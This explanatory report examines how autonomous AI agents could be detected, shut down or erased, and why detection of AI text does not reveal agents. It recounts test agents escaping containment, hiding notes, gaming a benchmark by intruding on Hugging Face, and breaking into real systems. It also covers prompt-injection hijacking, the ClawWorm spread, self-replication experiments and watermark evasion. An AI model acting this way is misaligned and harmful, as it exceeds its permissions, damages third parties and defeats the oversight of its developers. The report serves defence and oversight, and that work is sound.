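# Hunting and destroying autonomous AI agents online: detection, shutdown and collateral damage

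## What is an AI agent made of, and what would destroying one mean?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose its actions. It sends the model a description of its situation, carries out the action given in the reply, and repeats this until the task ends. Agents answer email, browse websites, write and run software and place orders, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Trading bots and ad-buying systems have also long worked unattended, but Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that an observer could mostly list in advance what such a program might do. Nobody can do this for an agent, because its steps depend on the model's replies as it works.

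Criminals have used AI agents to break into computers and run scams. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One proposed response is to find dangerous agents wherever they run and shut them down or erase them. But an agent has several parts in different places, often controlled by different companies, and an attack on one part can leave the rest working.

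### The parts, and one task

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. The harness is the ordinary program around it, which calls the model in a loop, holds the memory and operates tools such as a browser, a command line or a mailbox. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a system without the loop answers once and stops, and nobody would call it an agent.

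Suppose a café owner has an agent that checks a supplier's coffee price every morning and orders ten sacks whenever the price drops below $200. A timer starts the harness at seven o'clock. The harness puts together a text with the owner's instructions, a note from memory that yesterday's price was $212, and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains a request to use one of the tools to open the supplier's price page. The model cannot open the page itself, so the harness opens it, adds the price it finds there ($196) to the text, and sends the longer text back. The next reply contains a request to order ten sacks, so the harness logs in with the owner's password and places the order. Another reply contains a request to save a note in memory. The last reply names no tool, which ends the task in the design that *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*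 (2026) describes.

In this setup, the model doesn't need to retain anything between turns, because the harness supplies the record each time. A set of files lets the agent continue from one day to the next.

The division of labour also helps defenders. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) stresses that a model asked to send an email only emits a request. Conventional software executes the request, so an administrator can stop that software by ordinary means, such as cancelling a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, no matter what text the model produces.

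Other parts of an agent lie outside the software. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might spot AI systems beyond human control, lists hardware, interfaces to other services and money among the things an agent needs. An agent usually needs credentials (passwords and digital keys) to use those services. It normally also has an operator, the person or company that set it up and pays its bills.

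These parts differ in how easily someone can copy them and how easily someone can take them away:

| Part | Can someone copy it? | Can someone take it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, anyone who holds the file | A company can close access to a model on its own servers; nobody can recall a downloaded file |
| Harness | Yes, like any software | Only by deleting each copy |
| Memory | Yes | Only by deleting each copy |
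| Credentials | Yes, but cancelling one disables all its copies | Yes, the service that issued them |
| Computing power | No | Yes, whoever controls the machine or its electricity |
| Money | No | Often, a bank or payment company |
| Operator | No | Only the law can reach a person |

The files that distinguish one AI agent from another are its easiest parts to copy. The infrastructure it runs on is easier to take away, if the company or authority that controls it knows about the agent and is willing to act.

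### Hosted and self-hosted agents

Who can withdraw the things an agent needs depends mainly on where its model runs. A hosted agent's model runs on a company's servers, and the agent uses it through an account. A self-hosted agent's model runs on hardware that the operator, or the agent itself, controls.

"Hosted" describes only the model. The café's harness and memory may sit on the owner's laptop while every request goes to a model company, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the vendor. According to that paper, the vendor logs each call with its time, session and account, but does not see what the agent then does in the world. The vendor can cut off the agent by closing the account, but the harness and memory remain, and the operator can connect them to a different model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that most agents allow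 this with a single setting. The options include rival vendors, resellers that offer hundreds of models through one connection, relays that pass requests on under an arbitrary web address, and programs that run a model on the user's own machine. After the switch, the agent has a new model but the same memory, tools and task. For a hunter's purposes it is probably still the same agent, though perhaps a less able one.

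Self-hosting removes the vendor. It requires a copy of the weights, which developers of open-weight models publish for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes publication as irreversible because people store the files and post them again elsewhere, so no one can recall every copy. It also puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, so a self-hosted agent can still be capable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once a model is downloaded, there is no central point from which to observe how people use or alter it. A self-hosted agent still depends on a machine, electricity and usually a network connection, and whoever controls those can cut them off if they know which machine the agent is running on.

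Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators mostly rent models from vendors, because vendors have the best ones and renting is easy. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. The argument is plausible, but the known cases may overstate the share of malicious agents that run on vendors' models, because vendors have logs that make these cases more likely to come to light, while self-hosted agents leave no such logs.

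### Four things that "destroy" can mean

The mildest option is to block an agent from one site. The coffee supplier refuses the agent's connections or closes its customer account. The agent keeps running, and Perez observes that an agent cut off from one tool may try again, use another tool or take a different route. Blocking can be enough for the supplier, but it changes nothing for everybody else.

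A stronger measure is to stop the running process, the copy of the program that is active on a machine. Suppose the café's agent is self-hosted and has malfunctioned, so it now orders coffee every hour. Its weights, harness and memory sit on a rented server, and a nightly backup copies them to a second server at another company. A technician kills the process and the orders stop. On the hour, the timer restarts the harness, which loads the weights, reads its notes about the next order and resumes. The technician then deletes everything on the server, but anyone with the password to the backup can start the agent there, losing at most a day's notes. A dormant copy does nothing until someone or something starts it, but a replicator, an agent that can install working copies of itself on other machines, would not need to wait for a person.

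Agents also leave work behind. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Qinghua Lu, 2026) lists jobs passed to other agents, scheduled actions, saved instructions and programs that keep running by themselves. Stopping an agent can also trigger a program set to act when the agent's regular signal ceases. Lu proposes a protected record of everything an agent has started, which a controller would use to cancel the work and an independent checker would use to confirm that it has ended. A laboratory can keep such a record for its own agents, but a hunter who finds an unknown agent on a stranger's machine would have to reconstruct one.

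Cutting off an agent's resources goes further than ending its process. The vendor closes the account, the cloud company suspends the server, and other services cancel the passwords. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product of this kind, MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. These measures can also look complete when they are only partial. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's identity from removing it fully, because a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trusted links to other systems, ready for later use. Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt a running agent, from the model through the tools and servers to the power supply, and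 finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. Different parties control these places.

The most demanding aim is eradication, which means removing every working copy of the agent so that it cannot return. For an agent built on a public model, this has to mean erasing the particular installation, with its harness, memory and credentials, from every machine and backup. Erasing the weights everywhere would not be sensible, since harmless users hold the same file. If one copy of the harness remains with a network connection, it may be able to download the weights again.

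None of the four reverses what the agent has already done. The emails have gone out, and the café has its coffee.

### Finding, judging and removing

The fullest version of the hunting idea comes from the research organisation RAND. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread to the machines a rogue AI had occupied and erase it there. Vermeer calls the tool speculative and considers it for an extreme case, an AI that has spread across the world and threatens catastrophe. Police, cloud companies or security staff would carry out smaller hunts. Any hunt has to find the agent, judge that it is a proper target, and remove it.

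Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. In the July 2026 incident, as Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could inspect the test that had produced the attack. Chocron and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the victim observes the actions and network traffic while the vendor holds the account, and neither can link the two alone.

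Judging is difficult because at least three sorts of agent can produce the same hostile traffic.

- A hostile agent does what its criminal operator wants. Erase it and the operator can set up another, so a lasting remedy has to reach the operator, or at least the accounts and the money.
- A rogue agent acts outside the control and intentions of both its developer and its user. The OpenAI agents fit this description. Here the people responsible for the agent presumably want it stopped, and while they still control its model or servers, a telephone call to them may achieve more than an attack.
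- A hijacked agent belongs to a legitimate owner but follows someone else's instructions. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that reads a command planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. Perez cites a cruder case, in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent on his orders handed over its administrative privileges, deleted its files and shut itself down.

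Erasing a hijacked agent punishes its owner rather than the hijacker, and may destroy evidence or a service other people depend on. The owner needs a clean agent back. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends first containing the agent by cancelling credentials, blocking outgoing connections and isolating the affected machines. Investigators then preserve the records and rebuild the agent's instructions, add-ons and memory from protected sources. Replacing only the model would not be enough, because the planted instruction may be in the agent's memory.

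### Counting mistakes

Three terms describe how well a detector separates targets from everything else. A false positive is a harmless party that the detector wrongly flags as a target. Recall is the share of real targets that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged parties that are real targets. Take an invented search through 1,000 programs, 20 of which are proper targets:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
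|---|---|---|---|
| Proper targets | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless programs | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and precision is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The 12 false positives are just over 1% of the harmless programs but 40% of everything the hunter would destroy, and that 40% share rises as real targets become rarer.

Canale and Soulis show how such errors arise. They tested ways of spotting unapproved agents on office computers, and included "behavioural twins", programs built like agents except that they connect to a service other than an AI model. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of the twins and caught every agent in most runs, but they call their test bench too small to rank detectors.

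Even with a perfect score on that test, a hunter would still have most of the work of deciding what to destroy, because the test covers only whether a program is an agent. The café's ordering agent is one, but it is not a target when it is working normally.

The share of targets a hunt must find depends on its aim. Missing two targets in twenty matters little to a website operator who wants to reduce abuse. But if the twenty are copies of one self-replicating agent, the two that remain can replace the other eighteen.

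## Are there agents at large that would have to be hunted?

The attacks with Claude Code mentioned above show that hostile agents are already active on the internet, but it is usually better to target their operators and accounts than the agents themselves. Rogue agents also got loose several times in 2026, but the cases described below began in tests, and none of those agents is known to have kept running after the tests ended. There would be a much stronger reason to hunt a self-replicating agent that was running on machines without permission. Researchers have built such agents in laboratories, and Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that no complete one yet existed outside them.

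### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI measured how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working in isolated virtual computers, most of them without permission to contact one another. Containment failed, and agents reached the open internet. They also found a place on an internal system where they could leave each other notes, and then began to share discoveries and divide up the work. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble.

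| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent first reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an incident and start removing the agents' access |
| 8 July | Agents get out again and set up a new place for notes |
| 10–12 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and widen their access |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
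| 16 July | Hugging Face announces it publicly |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents, and they begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. When it published the disclosure, the company knew of unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI later established that the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

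The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes during the intrusion. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but had wrongly concluded from public documents that the answer alone would not earn the mark, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days for no gain. OpenAI also found agents adopting one another's goals, and some stopped working on their own task to collect access and passwords for what they called the "swarm". This is closer to the behaviour people fear from a replicator, though their aim was still to pass the test.

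As far as OpenAI has described the incident, the model itself kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so nobody had to search the internet for it. Staff stopped the test runs and locked away the weights.

OpenAI took much longer to recognise the problem. Fifty-five days passed between the first unauthorised connection and the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the staff who handled the July outage did not understand what it meant. They removed passwords and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the agents' notes as well, but the agents had a new set by 8 July. The clean-up failed even though OpenAI owned the system, because the staff did not know what they were removing.

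### The four Claude incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident. All four happened in security exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, and a configuration mistake had left the access open. Anthropic gives these outlines:

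- In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had failed to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that the systems were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

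These incidents were smaller than the one at OpenAI. Each run involved a single copy of Claude and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no contact with other agents, no attempt to hide and no goal beyond the exercise. The late discovery of the January break-in would be a problem for a hunter. Anthropic learned of it only in August, while going through stored transcripts, when the agent had been gone for some seven months.

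In July Anthropic blamed the attacks mostly on operational mistakes, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards carrying on. When researchers re-created the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The models in the real incidents lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products, and the company believes its newer monitors would have blocked such behaviour. But developers routinely test models without safeguards, so more escapes of this kind will probably follow.

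iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute saw its own case, together with the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, as part of a broader shift in risk as agents grow more capable.

### Can an agent copy itself to another machine?

If an agent escapes from a test but still depends on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it there. A replicator would have to run without those servers, so it needs a machine, a copy of some model's weights, a program to run the model and a way to reach the next machine.

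Researchers began measuring these abilities well before any model had them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the combination of acquiring resources, making copies and coping with difficulties that come up. The agents of the time completed only the easiest of its tasks. In 2025 the UK institute's *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested models on 20 families of tasks that covered getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a company, installing them elsewhere and staying in place there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families. Models could rent a cloud server or write a program that spread itself, but they struggled to pass identity checks and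 to set up an agent that would keep running. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating.

RepliBench tested the steps separately. By May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, was testing the whole sequence, in which an agent breaks into another machine, copies a model there and starts it without human help. The success rate had risen from 6% to 81% within a year. Palisade had deliberately made the target machines weak, so the experiment doesn't support the warning, quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that the world is close to a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". It does show that once an agent was inside a machine, installing and running a model was no longer much of an obstacle.

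The next month, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let such an agent spread through a mixed network of Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. A conventional worm such as WannaCry uses a fixed method of attack, so owners can halt it by repairing the flaw it exploits. This agent worked out a separate attack for each machine, reasoning with open-weight models that ran on machines it had already captured. Most small devices can't run a useful model, so each captured computer with a graphics processor did the reasoning for lightweight agents on weaker devices nearby, according to a summary on CleverHans, the research group's website. Repairing one flaw would not stop a worm of this sort, but switching off the few computers with graphics processors might cripple it.

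### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Graphics processors are expensive, and their owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for Anthropic, asked whether a replicator could run on household electronics instead. They ran three main tests, which news reports have sometimes merged into one. The model sizes are in parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

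| Question | Model | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a small model get itself running on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B, 9 billion parameters | Nine types, from small Nvidia boards to data-centre chips | Yes, on eight of the nine |
| Can cheap devices run a useful model together? | Gemma4-26B-A4B, 26 billion | 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each | Yes, at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Can an agent spread through a network? | GLM-5.2, 744 billion | Eight simulated Android devices | All eight in four of five trials, seven in the other |

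A token is a piece of a word, so at 0.39 tokens a second a 200-word email would take more than ten minutes to write. An agent needs far more text than that to install anything. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device at this speed would take 28 to 51 hours for the Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger Gemma, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

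In the spreading test, GLM-5.2 directed the operation from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it couldn't fit on the simulated devices or on the TV boxes in the second test, which had four gigabytes of memory each. Anthropic needed the large model because no other open-weight model it tried could complete the whole sequence without GLM-5.2 in charge. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They could also ask a larger model for help, but didn't use that option well.

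A home experiment gives some idea of such mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with one billion parameters on a cheap household computer and allowed it to control three listed devices. The model followed its rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. It was much smaller than any model Anthropic tested, but a single mistake of this kind can end an installation that has taken two days.

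Anthropic showed that a very large model can install a small one on a series of devices, and separately that small models can handle unfamiliar hardware. It did not show a model copying itself from one TV box to the next. The network was also easy to spread through, because the devices had a debugging connection that required no password and the agent didn't have to break in. Saxton notes that the researchers treat the spreading results as an upper bound for this reason. Unplugging the server with GLM-5.2 on it would have stopped the spread, though Llama would have stayed installed on eight devices.

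### An infection that travels between legitimate agents

All these replicators have to carry or download a model. ClawWorm, an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2026, spreads text instead. It targets agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. A single message gets an agent to write the worm's instructions into its saved settings, where they survive a restart. The agent then forwards the message to other agents it talks to.

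The worm doesn't need to steal computing power, because each victim already has a model that its owner pays for, possibly one of the best available. It also doesn't need to break into a machine in the usual sense. A hunter would find only ordinary agents with lawful owners, doing the worm's work alongside their normal jobs, and would need to clean these hijacked agents rather than destroy them.

ClawWorm has limits that a true replicator would not. It can reach only agents that accept messages from others, and a change to the harness could block this route for all of them at once. But the conditions it needs already exist, whereas a replicator on household devices won't be possible until small models improve. If something of this kind gets loose soon, a worm made of text seems more likely than one that carries its own weights.

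### How near is a replicator?

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in the spreading test by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Replicators that carry their own weights might follow soon after. A month before this forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger claim, suggesting that within a year an AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*.

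The forecast extends the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how able models are, for models of up to 30 billion parameters. This is reasonable up to a point, because small models have improved quickly and a general index probably reflects, to some extent, the ability to finish a long installation. But a model that reached GLM-5.2's level would only have matched its performance on a network without passwords, and would still have to work at the speed of a TV box. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told the news site Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the time to be really worried would be more like the summer of 2027. His estimate differs from the forecast by months, and he acknowledged that Anthropic may know more.

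John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that a replicator could find enough computing power. Replying to Amodei's September warning before the October tests, he argued in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an AI trying to take over the internet would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce, and people's help to get them. Anthropic's own figures support this for household devices. If a replicator took over as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet, which infected more than two million at its peak, it could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, at 15 devices per copy. Together, these copies would do the work of about 40 H100s, data-centre chips that are no longer the newest. Tom's Hardware adds that sending files of several gigabytes between so many devices would produce a lot of conspicuous traffic.

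A replicator could try to get around this limit by buying computing power. In 2024 the evaluation group METR described a "rogue replication" threat in which agents obtain a model's weights, earn money, for example by fraud, and spend it on computing power. They would spread across many hidden clusters of machines so that the authorities could not find them all. METR found no decisive barrier to this for sufficiently capable agents. The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 the UK institute's models had trouble with identity checks. During its escape, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address and failed to find a way to pay for one. It then found a free email service that did not require a number. Zhou and Freeman also raise the possibility of replicators in data centres, but their experiments did not demonstrate one.

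Vishal Misra of Columbia University, also answering the September warning, argued that the internet is protected by its variety, since it consists of billions of devices with different makers and operating systems, and no central switch. This is a strong defence against a conventional worm, which needs a separate method of attack for each kind of device. It is weaker against an agent that can work out the method as it goes, as the worm of Guan and colleagues did. Qwen's success on eight of nine hardware types also suggests this, but only for installation, because the model already had access to those machines. Misra is probably still right that no replicator could take over the whole internet.

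A hunt could become necessary long before that. A few thousand slow copies on neglected devices would not take over anything, but they could still commit fraud or attack a hospital, and somebody would have to remove them. Much of Misra and Thickstun's argument concerns the size of the worst case and does not rule out this smaller one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher about the October tests. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he described the work as an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. On the evidence of the tests, he has a point. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University took a middle position in the same news report, saying that the likelihood of replicators spreading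 on their own is unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

No agent of this kind has been found so far, at least by Anthropic's account. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," its researchers wrote in October, as quoted by Saxton. Some cryptocurrency developers have let trading agents publicly launch their own successors, but on infrastructure that people had built for the purpose. The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing on its own systems, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its break-ins. A slow replicator on strangers' TV boxes would have no developer looking through its records, but to stay hidden it would have to transfer many large files without anyone asking why.

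Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, raises the objection with the most practical consequences. He told Engadget he expects self-replicating models to arrive, but calls the term a misnomer for what Anthropic tested. A worm puts a complete copy of itself on every machine. Anthropic's TV boxes each held a fraction of a model, and in the spreading test the agent moved from device to device while GLM-5.2, the model it relied on, stayed on its own server. In Bailey's view, a real AI botnet would more likely install a small tool on most devices and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. He also thinks AI would mainly change who does the work. Mirai, a botnet that knocked large websites offline in 2016, already ran on many kinds of router and camera, but a person had to adapt it to each new type of chip. An agent might do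 that job more cheaply, but better passwords and regular updates would still protect the devices.

Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator would have no central point to shut off. If Bailey is right about its form, it would have something close to one, because most of the captured devices would depend on a much smaller number of machines large enough to run a capable model. Investigators could look for those machines first. They would lose that advantage if a model small enough to run on a TV box became able to spread by itself.

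## Does detecting AI-made content reveal the agent behind it?

Investigators hunting an AI agent need agent detection, which means judging whether the party acting in a session, on a machine or on a network is an AI agent. Companies already sell tools that recognise AI-written text, but these do content detection, which means judging whether AI made a text, image or recording. Many agents write in public, so investigators could look for such text as a first lead and try to trace it back to the machines behind the agent.

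A great deal of AI content probably has no agent behind it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The public web scans it used average about 1.6 billion suitable pages each, so even a perfect detector would flag nearly 400 million pages in one scan. Most of the increase came from sites that few others link to, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Many of their owners may just have used a chatbot to help them write.

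### How content detection works

A text classifier relies on wording alone. Some classifiers are trained on large sets of texts labelled as human or AI. Others, such as the free program Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to produce likely words. Some subjects call for unusual wording whether a human or an AI writes about them, so Binoculars uses a second model's predictions as a baseline and flags a text only if it is more predictable than the baseline would suggest.

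A classifier flags text whose wording resembles a model's, which can include text written by a person. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are out of date, but current ones still judge only the wording.

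A watermark goes into text as the model produces it. Often either of two words would work equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now derives the choice from a secret key and the few words before it. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it better than chance would explain. A match means that Claude probably wrote or processed part of the text, though a person may have written the original and had Claude translate it. Finding no match proves little, since the text may be too short or come from another company's model, which would use a different key.

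Editing makes a watermark much harder to detect. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, OpenAI's detector found the company's watermark in about 95% of 400-token passages, but in only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. Free tools that automate such rewriting appeared within hours of the first large watermark rollout in August 2026, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026).

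A signed provenance record is a note attached to a file that lists where the file came from and how people or programs have changed it. The company that issues the record signs it cryptographically, so others can check that it is genuine. The record is stronger evidence than a statistical score, but taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove it, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic's records show that Claude made or processed a file but contain nothing about the user. Free-form text can't carry such a record, so the European Union's code of practice accepts a watermark alone for it, according to the law firm Freshfields.

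### How often do text detectors get it wrong?

The answer depends heavily on the detector and the text. Visokay and colleagues ran two versions of the Pangram classifier on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, so almost every flag had to be a mistake. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh, a language they were not built for.

| Detector | Human text it judged | Wrongly flagged |
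|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, a paid service | Old web pages | 2 of 20,100 pages |
| Pangram's free version | Old pages in English only | 4.5% |
| Pangram's free version | Old pages in English and another language | 28.5% |
| TMR RoBERTa, free | Passages in Kazakh | 81.4% |

Visokay and colleagues set the free version of Pangram to mistake 1% of human texts in a standard test collection for AI writing, but it did far worse on real web pages. It also missed 28% of fully AI-written English texts in another collection, and almost two-thirds of those in other languages.

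Pangram 4's excellent result depends on what counts as a mistake. The old pages were purely human, so they included no borderline cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives from Pangram and its rival GPTZero on essays written before ChatGPT, but many more when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) calls false positives a major problem across the field, including for Pangram, particularly when AI text is defined by more than who first produced the words.

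Judging a whole website rather than a single page can help detect AI-made content. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, identified three obstacles: text detectors are too unreliable where AI text is rare, the menus, lists and privacy notices on web pages confuse them, and there was no collection of websites of known authorship to test on. They built a collection of 120 sites, half of them AI-made. They discarded pages without enough prose, ran the Binoculars detector on at least 15 pages per site and classified each site by the spread of its scores. This method classified all 120 sites correctly. Among 1,315 real sites archived entirely before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged 16, or 1.22%.

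In a follow-up, *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) reduced false positives to 0.12% while missing about 2% of AI sites. One of the remaining false positives was a site that hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that models predict it easily. But the detector missed all 67 sites that the researchers made in September 2026 with an updated commercial website builder, as well as every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector recognised all the new sites from the website builder, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

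Good detectors of AI text exist for those who can pay for them, but the pages they flag include the websites of plumbers and clinics, which He and Govindan list among the typical businesses with AI-written pages.

### Content and actor

| | A person acts | An AI agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI content | An applicant pastes a chatbot's essay into a university's form | An agent posts its model's replies in a forum |
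| Human content | A café owner writes to a supplier | Infected agents forward a worm message that a person wrote |

A content detector can separate AI-made text from human text (the rows of this table), but a hunter needs to know whether an agent is involved (the columns). The detector would flag the applicant, although there is no agent behind the text. It would miss the infected agents, the most dangerous of the four cases, because the worm message would rightly pass as human, just like the café owner's letter. In the forum it would correctly flag the text and lead to an agent, but that agent could be harmless and doing what its owner asked. Even a correct verdict on the text therefore doesn't settle whether there is anything to hunt.

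Many agents are not in the table because they publish nothing. Logging in, buying coffee and copying a database produce no prose to test. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that in the suspected Chinese campaign with Claude Code, the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work without human guidance. That work consisted of scouting networks, finding weaknesses and taking data. An intruding agent does write code and commands, but these are hard to watermark. Code usually has to be exact, which leaves few free choices in which to hide a pattern, and most commands are very short. The EU's code of practice does not require a watermark on free-form text below 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal.

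### How far can a watermark lead?

If investigators find a long, unedited text from a hosted rogue agent, a watermark may identify the company that runs its model, provided that the company used one. Anthropic applies its mark worldwide, including when other companies' programs call Claude, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would add its mark to text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex over the following weeks, but only in the EU. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, as the operators of many agents do, get the watermark only if they ask for it, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, and the operator of a criminal agent is unlikely to ask.

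Investigators would also need access to the detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to selected organisations, including law enforcement, and OpenAI gives access only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anyone who doesn't know which model wrote a text would have to try one company's detector after another.

Neither company's watermark identifies an account. This is a choice, and researchers have designed marks that would carry more information. *PURA* (2026) proposes one that could record the user, the time, the model version and the server process that handled the request. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes others that can identify individual users even when several of them combine their texts. A company could also trace a text to an account without a special mark by searching its own records for the passage. The EU's code treats such logging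 as a supplementary measure suited to text, according to the law firm PLMJ.

Finding an account would help because the vendor could close it, but it wouldn't locate a running copy of the agent. Ten copies of the café's harness could share one account and produce the same mark. Even the server process in PURA's scheme belongs to the vendor, while the harness may be on a laptop in another country. If the operator switched models, the agent's texts would carry another company's mark or none.

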